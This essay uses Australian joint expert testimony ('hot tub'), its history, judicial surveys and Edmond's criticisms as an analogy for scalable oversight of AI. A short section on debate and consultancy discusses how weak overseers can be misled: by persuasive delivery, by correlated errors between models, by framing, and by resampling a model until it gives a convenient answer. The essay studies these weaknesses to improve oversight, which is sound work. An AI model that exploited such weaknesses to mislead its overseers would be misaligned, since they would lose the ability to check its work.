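# Joint expert testimony in court as a model for overseeing AI systems

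## Lay judges, opposing experts and the overseers of AI models

Joint expert testimony is a court procedure for lawsuits that turn on specialist knowledge. Experts from the opposing sides meet before the trial, write down what they agree on and what they dispute, and then testify together before a judge who can question all of them at once. Australian courts have the longest experience with it. The procedure is meant to help a lay judge, meaning any decision-maker, whether a judge or a juror, who lacks expertise in the disputed matter. People who supervise AI systems face a similar problem when a system does work they cannot check, so they may be able to learn from the courts' experience.

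Learned Hand, later an American judge, described the (underlying) problem in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1901. Jurors need an expert because they do not know the subject, and the same lack of knowledge makes them unfit to choose between two experts who contradict each other. Hand thought that only a tribunal of specialists could properly test such claims. Courts have mostly kept their lay judges and told them to go by which witness seems more credible. Saks (2023), in *Expert Evidence*, a paper for American appellate judges, considers that advice "more of an illusion than a solution".

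### How courts ordinarily hear experts

In common-law countries, such as England, Australia and the United States, each side normally finds, briefs and pays its own expert, called a party-appointed expert. Each expert writes a separate report. At the trial, the lawyer who called the expert draws out the expert's opinion through questions (examination-in-chief), and the opposing lawyer then tries to undermine it (cross-examination). The other side's expert is questioned in the same way later, when that side presents its case. Rares (2017), writing as a judge of the Federal Court of Australia in *Using the "Hot Tub"*, points out that days or even weeks of other evidence can separate the two appearances. By then the context has shifted, and the judge has to compare answers to questions that were not quite the same. The experts complain that they may answer only what the lawyers ask, even when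 the question rests on a misunderstanding of their evidence.

Partisanship can enter this sequence without anybody lying. Rares cites Sir George Jessel, an English judge who recalled in 1876 that his solicitor in one case had to consult 68 experts to find one who supported their client. The court knew nothing of the other 67. A judge who hears one expert from each side sees an even split, whatever the balance of opinion in the field.

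Lawyers pick sympathetic experts, but working for one side also shifts an expert's views. Saks describes an experiment in which Daniel Murrie and colleagues paid 108 experts to review the same case files and randomly assigned each of them to one side. Without any prompting, the experts' views tilted towards the side that had hired them. Because the assignment was random, lawyers' choice of witnesses cannot explain the tilt. Psychologists call this tendency to read the evidence in favour of the hiring side "adversarial allegiance".

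In mid-1997 the Australian Institute of Judicial Administration sent a questionnaire to all 478 of the country's judges, and 244 replied. Freckelton, Reddy and Selby (1999), in *Australian Judicial Perspectives on Expert Evidence*, report that just over a quarter of those who answered the question on bias met it in experts "often", and another two thirds "occasionally". Asked to pick the most serious problem with expert evidence, 35% chose bias. Rares counts another 35% whose main complaint was how lawyers and experts presented or tested the evidence, adding together the answers for poor examination-in-chief (14%), poor cross-examination (11%) and difficult language from the expert (10%). The unrounded figures come to slightly over 34%, but his grouping is fair. About as many judges therefore saw the main problem in how evidence was presented or tested as in the bias of experts.

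About 22% of the same judges said they often had difficulty weighing one expert's opinion against another's, and 70% said they occasionally did. Over half of those who explained why said that the experts' views were irreconcilable. Clarity of explanation persuaded the judges most, with 52% ranking it first, compared with 24% for impartiality. But a clear explanation can be wrong, and a judge who cannot check the content may reward the delivery. The lawyers who choose the witnesses have even less reason to look for caution. In a survey of Dallas lawyers that Freckelton and colleagues cite, only 7% listed impartiality as an advantage in an expert, while 34% found tentativeness "distressing".

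These numbers have limitations. The judges chose from a list of problems that the researchers had drawn up, several objected that the word "bias" implied dishonesty, and those with strong views may have been more likely to reply. Martire (2016), in *Judicial attitudes towards expert evidence*, says that the findings can no longer be considered current. The numbers also reflect only the judges' opinions, and a judge who cannot follow an expert's reasoning may not be able to tell a biased expert from an honest one who disagrees.

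Freckelton and colleagues doubted that procedural reform could do much about irreconcilable views. An example from Rares suggests they were too pessimistic about at least some cases. In a suit over financial advice, two experts seemed to disagree about whether a client's family home belonged in an assessment of investment risk. One was assessing the risk of all the client's assets together. The other was assessing how likely the investments were to fail so badly that the client would have to sell the home, which requires leaving the home out of the calculation. The difference emerged when they testified together, and the judge found that they broadly agreed on the analysis. This single example, from an enthusiast for the procedure, shows that a lay judge may be unable to tell when apparently irreconcilable experts are merely answering different questions, but it does not show how often experts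 do so.

### What judges and jurors miss

In the United States, a judge decides whether a jury may hear an expert. Kovera and McAuliff (2000), in *The effects of peer review and evidence quality on judge evaluations of psychological science*, directly tested how well judges assess research by giving them a description of an expert's study. The study was either sound or had one of three flaws: no control group, a confound (a second difference between the groups that could itself explain the result), or experimenters whose expectations might have influenced the outcome. The judges were as likely to admit the flawed research as the sound research, and publication in a peer-reviewed journal made no difference.

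Only 17% of the judges would have admitted the evidence. Most would have excluded it whether the study was sound or flawed, so the problem was not credulity. Scientific training helped a little. Trained judges rated the sound study higher than untrained judges did, and the confounded study lower, but training did not help them spot the missing control group or the possible bias from the experimenters' expectations.

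These judges worked from written descriptions, whereas at a real trial an opponent could try to expose the flaw. Margaret Kovera's laboratory has tested whether this helps jurors, and she summarises the results on her website under *Expert Evidence*. Cross-examination did not seem to make jurors more sensitive to flaws in method. Testimony from an opposing expert made them more sceptical of expert evidence in general, but no better at telling good research from bad. Jurors apparently took the disagreement as a sign that experts testify for whoever pays them, or that the science is unsettled.

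Hearing experts from only one side is also risky. Saks points out that the absence of disagreement then makes it look as though there is nothing to disagree about. *Expert Evidence in Criminal Law*, by Alghrani and Bennett, discusses the English trial of Lucy Letby, a nurse whom a jury convicted in 2023 of murdering seven infants. The prosecution relied heavily on medical experts. The defence had obtained reports from its own experts but called none of them to testify about the medicine. It relied on cross-examination instead, which Alghrani and Bennett think puts an unrealistic burden on lay jurors. The Court of Appeal refused Letby leave to appeal. In February 2025 her legal team presented the findings of fourteen specialists who disputed the prosecution's medical account. Whichever account is right, the jury did not see two medical experts disagree at the trial.

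### Conference, joint report and concurrent evidence

The Australian procedure changes what the experts have to do, but each side still chooses and pays its own. It has three parts, which people often treat as one under the nickname "hot tub".

- **The expert conference** is a meeting before trial, usually without lawyers, at which opposing experts who have already written their own reports look for where they agree and differ.
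- **The joint report** is the document that comes out of that meeting. It lists the agreed points, the disputed points and short reasons for each dispute.
- **Concurrent evidence** is the testimony itself, with the experts sitting together in court and the judge leading or sharing the questioning. Only this part is, strictly, the hot tub.

Sometimes the conference nearly settles the dispute. Rares has seen experts discover that each would accept the other's conclusion given the other's assumptions, which leaves only a question of fact for ordinary witnesses to settle. Otherwise the experts testify together in court. In Rares's account, each explains the main issues in their own words and then comments on what the others have said, and they may question one another. The lawyers cross-examine topic by topic, and a lawyer who does not follow an answer can ask their own side's expert what is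 wrong with it. Rares thinks that this discourages evasion, because each expert is sitting near a colleague who would recognise an evasive answer.

Practice is less uniform than this suggests. In *Merton and the Hot Tub* (2009), Edmond, a legal scholar who observed a number of sessions, describes an opening discussion, often directed by the judge, followed by a period much more like an ordinary trial, with the lawyers back in control. How much freedom the experts get depends on the court, the judge and the case.

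Two other arrangements are easy to confuse with this one. The two sides can agree on a single joint expert instead of each calling their own, or the judge can choose a court-appointed expert. In the United States, Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence gives judges that power, and its drafters expected the mere possibility of an appointment to restrain the parties' experts. Both arrangements aim to reduce partisanship by changing who picks the witness. But a lone neutral expert may make a mistake that nobody present is equipped to point out, and Jessel complained of how hard it was to find an unbiased expert. With concurrent evidence, the court accepts partisan experts and tries to learn from their disagreement.

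### The overseer as a lay judge

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let a weaker overseer, either a person or a less capable model, judge the work of a more capable AI system. In one such method, debate, two models argue for opposing answers to a question and the weaker judge decides between them. Researchers compare it with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge decides whether to believe it. Debate is much like an ordinary trial, except that each model is both expert and advocate. Consultancy is more like a trial in which the jury hears experts from only one side. Neither method, in its basic form, includes anything like the expert conference, where the two sides first work out what they disagree about.

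Like a lay judge, the overseer must decide a question without being able to assess the reasoning directly. Someone who has to approve a long proof or a large program that a model wrote may understand every word of the model's explanation and still not know whether it is correct.

A human expert has a fee, a reputation and a duty to the court, none of which has an obvious counterpart in a model. A debating model is partisan by design, because somebody assigns it a side. An overseer can also ask a model the same question a hundred times, which no judge can do with a witness, but this makes it very easy to do what Jessel's solicitor did and keep asking until someone gets a convenient answer.

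Whether a procedure helps a judge in this position depends on who frames the dispute, whether the experts' errors are independent, and whether the judge can verify anything.

A judge can only rule on the disagreement that reaches the courtroom, so who frames it matters. When experts testify in the ordinary sequence, the lawyers frame it, sometimes so badly that two experts spend two days answering different questions. A conference between the experts gives them much of that power. They know better than the lawyers where they disagree, but they can also decide between themselves what the judge will never examine. At the extreme this becomes expert capture, in which the people being assessed set both the question and the range of acceptable answers. In a debate between AI models, whoever writes the question and assigns the two answers frames the disagreement, and both answers may be wrong.

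How much two experts' agreement is worth depends on how independent they are. Suppose each is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they agree, they are right about 94% of the time. If the second simply copies the first, their agreement adds nothing, and they are right 80% of the time. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, and asks why their number should make his opinion any more credible. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that the principle behind the example is not true in general. The objection has some force, because a follower who chooses carefully whom to follow gives an outsider some evidence about the leader, but this requires the follower to have some judgement of his or her own. Two copies of one model, or two models trained on much the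 same data, may make mistakes on the same questions (correlated errors), in which case their agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems to the overseer.

Goldman separates an expert's esoteric statements, whose truth a novice cannot assess, from exoteric ones, which the novice can check now or later. For esoteric statements, the novice has to rely on indirect signs, such as whether one expert keeps producing rebuttals that the other never answers. Goldman admits that these signs need careful handling, because a well-coached witness can imitate them. Using them well may also take some of the expertise the novice lacks. Exoteric statements give the novice a much more reliable basis for judgment, since someone who isn't an engineer can still see whether a beam held.

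Courts have few such checks. Martire and Edmond (2017), in *Rethinking Expert Opinion Evidence*, argue that expertise is demonstrably superior performance on a specific task, and that people acquire it where they get accurate feedback. Forensic scientists mostly lack that feedback, because the truth in real casework usually stays unknown and a verdict is a poor substitute for it. For the same reason, judges usually can't find out whether they believed the right expert. Overseers of AI models sometimes can get accurate feedback, because they can run tests on a program or ask a model questions whose answers are already known. Martire and Edmond give the example of a forensic psychologist who is excellent at administering a risk-assessment test but bad at predicting who will be dangerous, two skills that look the same to an outsider. Similarly, a model's record on questions that people can check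 may be a poor guide to its performance on the rest.

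## Australia: how joint testimony began, and Gary Edmond's criticism of it

In *Re Queensland Independent Wholesalers* (1995), four economists gave evidence to Australia's Trade Practices Tribunal, which decided competition cases. Justice Lockhart, who presided, wanted to take them out of "the adversary process as far as possible", and he explained in his decision how the Tribunal went about it. Edmond reprints the passage as one of the earliest documented examples of concurrent evidence.

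The economists had already submitted written statements. The Tribunal heard all the other evidence before calling them, so that they could address the facts as they had emerged. It then swore in all four, and each in turn explained their opinion on the issues the evidence had raised. In a second round, each gave an opinion of the others' opinions. The lawyers cross-examined only after that. They could finish with one economist before starting on the next, as in an ordinary trial, or take one subject at a time and question any or all of the four on it. Re-examination, in which lawyers question their own witness again to repair damage from cross-examination, followed the same pattern. The explanations and questioning took three and a half hours in all.

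Lockhart had mostly changed the order in which people spoke. He mentions no expert conference or joint report in his account, and he describes the economists commenting on each other's evidence but not questioning each other. The round of comments still matters because the Tribunal heard what each economist thought of the others' evidence before any lawyer asked a question. Lockhart thought this had helped, but he was judging his own procedure, and nobody knows how long the same four economists would have taken if they had testified one at a time.

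It was probably not the first such session. Edmond traces the basic technique to experiments in the 1970s. Rares mentions an insurance case in 1985, and says that by 1992 Sir Laurence Street had published standard directions for using the technique in arbitrations. Garry Downes, then president of another tribunal, told New South Wales barristers that he would stay out of the "unseemly debate" over whether Lockhart or somebody else had thought of it (Administrative Appeals Tribunal, 2006).

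### From a few tribunals to the ordinary courts

For years only a few judges used joint testimony, and only occasionally. It became ordinary practice because concern about biased experts and expensive trials reached Australia, partly from England, in the late 1990s. It also helped that most of Australia had effectively abolished civil juries by the late 1980s, because a judge sitting alone can ask questions freely and has to write out reasons for preferring one expert to another.

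The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed federal government decisions until a new body replaced it in 2024, was an early adopter of joint testimony. A 2004 paper on the Tribunal's website quotes a recommendation by the Australian Law Reform Commission that the Tribunal and the Family Court should write rules for hearing experts in panels, modelled on the Federal Court's rules. The Tribunal made its first significant use of the procedure in a case it decided in 2001, but it was still asking for comments on draft guidelines in October 2008, according to the NSW Bar Association's *AAT expert evidence guidelines* (2008).

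The Land and Environment Court of New South Wales, which hears planning and environmental disputes, came to concurrent evidence less directly. Peter McClellan, its chief judge in the early 2000s, became the best-known advocate of concurrent evidence, but he also encouraged the use of a single neutral expert instead. Justice Pepper of that court reports in a 2015 conference paper, *'Hot-Tubbing'*, that the court had 171 court-appointed experts between March 2004 and April 2005. In 2010 it had none, and only five experts whom the parties had chosen jointly. Pepper attributes the change partly to doubts that court-appointed experts were fair to the parties, and partly to the court's use of commissioners with specialist knowledge. By 2015 concurrent evidence was the norm there. McClellan had meanwhile moved to the state's Supreme Court, where he remained an advocate of it.

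The written rules cover what happens before the hearing in much more detail than what happens in it. Under the Federal Court Rules 2011, a judge can order experts to confer, write a joint report and testify concurrently. In October 2016 the Federal Court's chief justice issued a practice note on expert evidence, with a code of conduct that, according to Rares, all of Australia's superior courts use. Under the code, an expert's duty to assist the court overrides any duty to the client. In New South Wales, the Uniform Civil Procedure Rules give judges similar powers. Pepper divides the process into seven stages, only three of which take place in the courtroom, and says that her court's practice notes did not prescribe how to run the session itself, so each judge decides.

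Criminal courts have been slower to adopt concurrent evidence. Pepper writes that Australian courts use it in civil and criminal cases, with and without juries. Rares, writing two years later, is more guarded. He knows of criminal cases in New South Wales that used it with the parties' consent and without a jury. In one, a dangerous-driving trial, two experts disputed how fast a vehicle had crossed a dune and whether it had left the ground. He sees problems with using it before a jury, including whether a court can make an unwilling defendant call an expert during the prosecution's case.

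Joint testimony is supposed to help lay judges, but some of the bodies with the most experience of it have specialist members. Downes (2011), in *Practice, Procedure and Evidence in the Administrative Appeals Tribunal*, lists members with expertise in aviation, engineering, medicine and pharmacology, and the law required him to consider such knowledge when he chose who should hear a case. When the Tribunal had to decide whether some chlorine-free swimming pool products endangered public health, a professor of pharmacology sat beside him. Most hearings had only one member, who may well have been a lawyer. But where a specialist sat on the bench, a smooth session is weak evidence of how the procedure would work for a judge who could not follow the chemistry.

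### A wine boundary and eight elephants

The Administrative Appeals Tribunal first used the procedure on a large scale in a case about the boundary of the Coonawarra, one of Australia's most prestigious wine regions. Winemakers inside the boundary could put the name on their bottles. No single profession could say where the boundary should go, so the Tribunal heard several panels. One had experts in viticulture, horticulture, hydrology and wine production. Another had experts in viticulture, cartography, geography and soil science. Historians and people who knew wine marketing appeared on other panels.

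The parties had expected the hearing to take six months, and it took five weeks. Downes cites this impressive difference in support of concurrent evidence, but the six months was only an estimate, and he does not separate the effect of the panels from that of the Tribunal's other case management.

On a mixed panel, a soil scientist and a historian can both be right about the Coonawarra and still draw different boundaries, because one is describing the ground and the other is describing how people have used the name. A judge who hears them together can ask which of these matters legally, a question on which neither expert has special authority. Mixing fields also carries a risk, because a lay judge may take a cartographer's disagreement with a viticulturist about vines for a disagreement between equals. Edmond asks how similar the experts' fields have to be to keep the session from becoming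 "intellectually suspect".

Experts within one field can disagree just as much. In 2005 Downes heard a challenge to plans by the Sydney and Melbourne zoos to import eight Asian elephants. All sixteen experts had doctorates in disciplines connected with animal behaviour, but some had made their careers in zoos and others had studied animals in the wild. The Tribunal heard all their evidence in four hearing days. Two of the experts, the head of wildlife at an animal-welfare charity and the director of an association of zoos, were in different parts of the United Kingdom and could confer only by telephone. They produced several pages of agreed and disputed points without lawyers present. At the hearing the charity's expert began by summarising the document. He said they both wanted better conditions for captive elephants and knew the limits of the main reports on the subject, but disagreed about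 breeding and about importing more animals. The association's director accepted his summary.

This is about the best result a judge can get from the procedure. The experts held different views because they had had different careers, and the Tribunal learned exactly where they disagreed. Downes doubted that a single expert from either background could have presented the alternatives as fairly.

### What Edmond saw and heard

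Edmond spent months watching hearings in 2007 and 2008 and held more than fifty formal interviews with experts, lawyers, judges and court staff in New South Wales. Most of the sessions he observed had two stages.

The judge usually presides over the opening stage, may suggest topics or steer the experts towards legally relevant points, and often asks many questions. The experts sometimes speak at length and in very general terms. Lawyers and the other experts can interrupt, at first mostly to ask for explanations. Before the end of this stage or the whole session, somebody usually asks the experts if they want to add or correct anything.

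Then the lawyers take over. They mostly skip examination-in-chief and cross-examine the other side's experts in the usual order, except that they can now ask one witness to comment on another's answer. Edmond noticed that after the judge has spent an hour or two encouraging a friendly discussion, the lawyers are not always sure how hard they may press, and the experts are not sure how far they still have to confine themselves to the question. One barrister told Edmond that he would cross-examine properly whether the judge liked it or not.

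The conversation between experts that makes the procedure appealing does not always happen. Another barrister said that experts in the witness box were more likely to ask each other for a pencil than to point out a mistake. One expert said that he very rarely volunteered anything unless the person presiding asked. Edmond chose these remarks because they expressed a doubt missing from the judges' speeches, so they show the range of experience but not how common each opinion is. Overall, he had the impression that lawyers tended to dislike concurrent evidence and that experts generally liked it, though the experts were less sure about the conferences before trial.

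The experts liked joint testimony for somewhat different reasons than the judges had in mind. Several thought that opposing experts were sometimes incompetent, and welcomed a chance to show this in public. That may be useful to a court, but it is not the collegial spirit that the speeches describe.

### The judges' case

Judges who favour the procedure make several claims for it, which need different kinds of evidence. The easiest to accept is that it helps them understand the expert evidence better. Justice Heerey of the Federal Court, like Rares, found it easier to compare experts who testified at the same time. McClellan said he heard the experts' views in their own words, without an advocate's skill colouring them. In one of Rares's cases, about pharmaceuticals, the experts drew molecular structures on a shared whiteboard, each in a different colour, and the printout became part of the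 evidence. A judge would plausibly learn more from that than from two separate cross-examinations.

They also say that it saves time. Rares remembers a valuation case from his years as a barrister in which the experts' reports made a pile more than a metre high. By the hearing, joint reports had settled nearly everything except the valuation itself, and the few other remaining points took between 10 and 30 minutes each. Two of the four valuers put the value of an easement at $20 million to $30 million, and the other two put it at about $1 million. They finished in a day and a quarter, but Rares would have expected ordinary cross-examination to take well over six days. In a planning case that Edmond cites, a tribunal in Western Australia thought that it had done in less than a day what would otherwise have taken a week or more.

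The judges' estimates are all comparisons with a trial that never took place, and they cover only the court's time. Experts also charge for the days they spend conferring and drafting. One of Edmond's interviewees said that the cost to his clients had risen by 150% while the court's costs seemed to have fallen. That is one person's figure and no better than the judges' estimates, but it includes a cost they leave out.

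Some of the testimony in favour is also less independent than it looks. McClellan said in a speech in March 2005 that experts and their professional organisations gave the procedure "overwhelming support". The New South Wales Law Reform Commission reported the same in June, and Rares quotes the Commission. But the Commission's sentences follow McClellan's speech almost word for word, so the speech and the report probably count as one piece of evidence. Pepper also cites McClellan when she says that her court needs only about half the time for expert evidence. Edmond's interviews are better evidence of the experts' approval than the speeches, because they are a separate source and he had no wish to make the procedure look good.

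The boldest claim is that concurrent evidence makes experts less partisan. Heerey thought that experts become more moderate when they leave the client's side to sit beside a respected colleague. Pepper says that extreme opinions have become rare, and that experts can concede a point more easily in a private meeting than in front of the client. This matters a good deal in her court, where experts are few and those who want more work have a reason to keep the client happy.

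Downes defended the procedure on different grounds. He did not think bias was a serious problem. After 32 years as a barrister, he believed that experts very rarely shaped their evidence to suit a client, and he did not mind "hired guns" as long as their opinions were sustainable. He feared that a court would hear only one opinion. A retired judge, Hal Sperling, had described a trial that turned on whether a surgeon had left a radioactive substance in a patient's lungs. Two experts looked at the same X-ray, and one found the substance obvious while the other saw nothing unusual. Sperling asked what a judge could do with such evidence. Downes answered that appointing a single expert would not solve the problem, because the court might appoint either of those two, and its choice would then decide the case.

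This argument assumes only that a judge can learn something from hearing both experts, even if they behave no better when they sit together. An X-ray that two qualified people read in opposite ways is a hard test of that assumption.

### The Administrative Appeals Tribunal's evaluation

Downes also reported a study of concurrent evidence, which is rarer than a judge's opinion of it. The Tribunal ran the study in its injury and illness cases, which mostly concerned compensation for federal employees and benefits for veterans. These cases suited a test because the experts were mostly doctors, and people often complained that the same doctors always appeared on the same side. The Tribunal used the procedure in nearly 50 selected cases, recorded statistics on them, and collected opinions from its members, the lawyers and the experts.

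Downes told the New South Wales barristers' association that reciting the statistics "would not be a good idea". He gave only the conclusion that concurrent evidence was generally effective and that people broadly liked it, "even" the lawyers. Edmond, however, found that lawyers on average disliked it. They may both be right, because Edmond spoke to people from several courts, and his interviewees objected especially to the idiosyncratic ways individual judges ran the sessions.

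The evaluation was an advance on anecdote, and Downes believed that no other court or tribunal had scientifically evaluated any way of giving evidence. But it covered selected cases, and he mentions no comparison group that the Tribunal heard in the ordinary way. The participants themselves judged the procedure just after taking part, at the request of the institution that was promoting it. Downes also doesn't describe any check on whether the Tribunal's decisions were correct, which would have been very hard to arrange. So the study is evidence that participants found the procedure workable, even with doctors who testify for a living, but it doesn't show whether hearing two doctors together made a Tribunal member more likely to believe the right one.

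The Tribunal's successor may provide better data if it keeps suitable records. In a submission on the new body's design, the Kaldor Centre Data Lab (2023) recommended that the body collect and publish statistics on its decisions in every division.

### Merton's norms and the argument behind the reform

Edmond's main objection is to the theory of expertise he finds in the judges' speeches. In 1942 the American sociologist Robert Merton described four norms that he thought made up the ethos of science. Scientists should judge claims by impersonal standards, whoever makes them (universalism), share their findings (communism, which later writers often call communalism), put the truth ahead of their own interests (disinterestedness), and test claims before accepting them (organised scepticism). The judges do not cite Merton, but Edmond thinks they have unknowingly adopted a simplified version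 of these norms and treat it as a description of how real experts behave whenever lawyers leave them alone.

Put together from the speeches that Edmond quotes, the argument for the reform goes roughly like this:

1. Expert evidence misleads courts largely because working for one side makes experts partisan.
2. Experts in their normal working lives are open, impartial and critical of each other.
3. If they meet without lawyers and testify beside a colleague, they will go back to behaving in that way.
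4. The opinions that they then give are more reliable, so the judge can decide more accurately.

Edmond disputes every step. On partisanship, he argues that all experts have commitments, whether to a theory, a method, a profession or a source of money. Lawyers choose experts whose views already suit their case, and he suspects that this choice matters far more than any later pressure on the expert. If so, seating experts together won't help much, because they sincerely believe what they are saying. Judges also have no reliable way to tell an honest refusal to agree from a stubborn one.

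Edmond may have underrated the pressure on experts to favour their own side. Murrie and colleagues' experiment, which came after his article, found adversarial allegiance even though no lawyer had chosen the experts. But the finding also does little to support joint testimony, because the bias appeared in how the experts scored the case files, and in the usual Australian sequence experts have read the files and written their reports before they meet.

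Edmond disputes the idea that scientists normally follow Merton's norms, citing the sociologist Ian Mitroff, who studied NASA scientists in the early 1970s. The scientists broke the norms so regularly, and justified it so readily, that Mitroff proposed "counter-norms" to describe their behavior. Some of the most eminent were secretive, resented criticism and stuck to pet theories despite contrary evidence, and their colleagues did not necessarily think less of them or their results. Edmond adds that commercial money has since given researchers more reasons to be secretive and self-interested.

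This is good evidence against an idealized view of science, but the reform can be justified without that view. The judges need only show that experts are somewhat more candid with a colleague beside them than under cross-examination alone, and a study of secretive NASA scientists doesn't test that. A test would have to give the same experts the same case under both procedures, or assign experts to one or the other at random. Neither Edmond nor the judges had such an experiment.

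Edmond questions whether sitting beside a colleague would change how an expert behaves. In an ordinary trial the opposing expert is often already in the courtroom, listening to the testimony and reading the transcripts. Joint testimony moves that person a few yards and lets them answer the same day instead of a week later. He also points out that science itself has lost some confidence in peer review. Leading medical journals, worried about commercial influence, now require authors to disclose conflicts of interest and register clinical trials in advance. Edmond observes that the journals adopted these court-like rules just as the courts began to rely on the scientific spirit.

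Edmond's point about the few yards is too hasty. An expert who sits behind the lawyers can only pass them notes, and the judge hears only what the lawyers make of them. In the witness box, the expert can answer the other expert aloud. This may not make the other expert any more honest, but the judge learns at once that somebody competent disagrees, and why.

The reported cases don't settle whether joint testimony works well. In one, two experts conferred during the hearing, came to agree on every question about what some farmland could support, and drew a plan of it together. In another, the judge said the session "degenerated" into "an interdisciplinary brawl". In a third, the experts could not agree on a record of what they had said at their conferences. Edmond collected the failures and the judges remember the successes, but nobody has counted how often each occurs.

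The weakest step in the argument is the one from better behaviour to better decisions. Edmond's example is *Halverson v Dobler* (2006), in which McClellan had to decide whether a doctor's failure to order an electrocardiogram was negligent and had led to a patient's catastrophic brain injury. McClellan praised the concurrent sessions warmly. He wrote that the cardiologists were objective and helpful, but that they still disagreed on critical issues at the end. He was also impressed by one of the general practitioners, who had made reasonable concessions. Edmond replies that a readiness to concede is a poor guide to whether an opinion rests on sound methods or has support in the medical literature. It is one of the indirect signs that Goldman warned about. Geoffrey Davies, a former Queensland appeal judge, feared this outcome, in which the session leaves the judge with two convincing but opposed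 opinions and has weakened neither.

Edmond accepts that concurrent evidence can help judges to understand the evidence and can shorten trials. He disputes the claims about partisanship and reliability, which have little support in the Australian record. A lay judge most needs help in patent cases, where everything depends on a conflict within a field of expertise, but Rares himself concedes that concurrent evidence is unlikely to help there and that a specialist sitting with the judge may be better.

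Later research suggests that procedure can change how scientists behave, though not by trusting in their ethos. In *The New Psychology of Expert Witness Procedure*, Chin, San Roque and McFadden (2020) found limited evidence that reforms involving several experts work as intended, and looked to recent reforms in science for alternatives. One is preregistration, in which researchers commit to a method before they see the data. After the United States required it for clinical trials, the share of large, publicly funded heart and lung trials that found no benefit rose from 43% to 92%. Other things may have changed over the same years, but the size of the shift suggests that many earlier successes had depended on choices researchers made after seeing their results. A court could similarly have experts state, before they read the client's file, which method they will use and what would change their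 minds.

### Expert capture, and the judges' replies

Experts who gain control over what the judge hears may use it for their own benefit. Edmond's article contains the main elements of this criticism, though he does not use the term "expert capture".

Edmond imagines three neurosurgeons who are on opposite sides of a case but share professional interests, and who meet in private before the trial. By agreeing, they can end the lawsuit, avoid cross-examination and still collect their fees. They can also influence how far the law holds neurosurgeons liable for their mistakes. Once they have signed a joint report, it is very hard to reopen what they settled. In New South Wales, nobody can disclose at the hearing what the experts said in their conference unless the parties agree or somebody alleges bad faith. His interviews suggest that control can also pass to one person innocently. One expert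 always offered to write the joint report and was amazed that the others let him, since "you take control of the whole process".

Rares answers that experts value their reputations, and that they often agree on critical points even when this defeats their own client's case. He takes this as a sign of independence. This is a fair reply to the charge that experts say whatever the lawyers want, but it doesn't answer Edmond, because neurosurgeons who were protecting their profession would also agree against a client's interests, and an outsider couldn't tell the two kinds of agreement apart. Edmond, however, offers a motive and an opportunity but no documented case in which experts did this. The danger also varies with the subject. Splitting the difference probably does no harm when two town planners disagree about the height of a building, but it may when doctors disagree about whether a colleague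 was negligent.

Queensland's Planning and Environment Court shows how hard it is to guard against both dangers at once. Its experts meet without the parties or their lawyers before writing individual reports. According to Pepper's summary of his views, Judge Rackemann of that court considers this better than waiting for concurrent evidence at trial. Meeting early gives experts less time to commit themselves in writing to a partisan position. But the court never sees what each expert thought before the meeting, so it is less likely to notice if one of them gave way or if they all left something out.

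Capture can happen without scheming, because experts from one field may share an assumption that none of them thinks to question. Chin and colleagues note that many forensic techniques have never been shown to work, and that this may be a bigger problem than partisanship. Two examiners who both trust such a technique could confer in good faith and report that they agree. The best reply in the judges' record is the mixed panel, as in the Coonawarra case, where people from other fields were there to ask why the soil should decide the matter. Downes's elephant hearing did something similar within one field by including experts on elephants in zoos and experts on elephants in the wild. Yet the usual rule in New South Wales is that experts "of the same discipline" confer and write the joint report, so a shared assumption may already be on the list of agreed facts by the time outsiders hear about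 it.

In an ordinary trial, cross-examination protects against this, because a lawyer with no stake in the profession can attack the assumption. In 2009 Edmond gave concurrent evidence qualified approval, on the condition that lawyers could still cross-examine in this way. He argued that adversarial questioning constantly reminds courts of the limits of expertise. Rares replies that nothing stops a lawyer from cross-examining in the traditional way during a concurrent session, even on an expert's honesty, and that he has seen it work. Pepper agrees that it is possible, but says that attacking an expert's credibility can be difficult with the other experts sitting there.

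Edmond's later work makes the loss look smaller. Chin and colleagues cite reviews of trial transcripts, by Edmond and others, which found that cross-examination did not always expose weaknesses in expert evidence and sometimes gave prosecution witnesses a chance to repair their testimony. These reviews concern forensic science in criminal trials, where the defence often cannot afford an expert to tell its lawyer what to ask. A lawyer in a concurrent session at least has an expert available. But that expert usually comes from the same field as the witness, and is no more likely to question what everyone in the field believes.

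## The joint report: how courts have experts write down what they dispute

The experts' joint report usually settles what lawyers will question them about. The points they agree on mostly drop out of the trial, and the judge concentrates on the rest. Courts in England, New South Wales, Queensland and Colorado have experts write much the same document, but these courts differ on whether each expert writes a separate report first, whether the judge sees the joint one, and how firmly they hold experts to what they signed.

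### England: separate reports first

Under Civil Procedure Rule 35.12, an English court can order the opposing experts to discuss the case, identify the issues within their expertise and agree where they can. The court may specify the issues. It can then order a joint report, which English lawyers call a joint statement.

The experts have normally written separate reports by then. *Mayr & Ors v CMS Cameron McKenna Nabarro Olswang LLP*, by the law firm Fenwick Elliott, describes the usual sequence in a £65 million claim against a firm of solicitors. The court told the two sides to exchange their experts' reports, then have the experts meet and write a joint statement, and finally exchange supplemental reports. A judge who receives all of these can compare each expert's views before and after the meeting. *Experts Joint Statement*, by the Academy of Experts, a professional body, adds that the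 joint statement should itself record and explain any significant change of opinion.

Nobody may refer to the experts' discussion at trial unless the parties agree, but the joint statement that comes out of it is disclosed. Lawyers don't attend unless the court orders otherwise or everybody consents. Some practitioners would like a lawyer present to keep the experts on the legal issues, but St John's Chambers' *Part 35 and the Experts' Joint Statement* (2019) warns that a lawyer who chairs the discussion would have to be independent.

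Experts do not need their client's permission to sign the joint report, and what they agree does not bind the parties unless the parties expressly accept it. This makes it easier for an expert to concede a point, because the concession does not automatically lose the client's case. In practice, though, a party that disputes an agreed point has to contradict a report its own expert signed, often without another witness to call.

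### New South Wales: a duty to try to agree

In New South Wales, rule 31.23 of the Uniform Civil Procedure Rules makes a code of conduct binding on experts, and rule 31.24 lets the court order them to confer and write a joint report. According to McClellan's *Concurrent evidence*, a guide for the state's judges, the court can tell the experts which facts to assume. It can also let the lawyers attend, keep them out, or appoint an independent person to run the meeting. The Land and Environment Court of NSW notes that the court may order the conference before the experts write their own reports or, as is usual in England, afterward.

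The parties still have a large say in the questions. In personal injury cases in the state's Supreme Court, they have 14 days after serving all the expert reports to agree on what the experts will discuss. If they can't agree, they have to go back to the court for directions. The court prefers questions that the experts can answer briefly.

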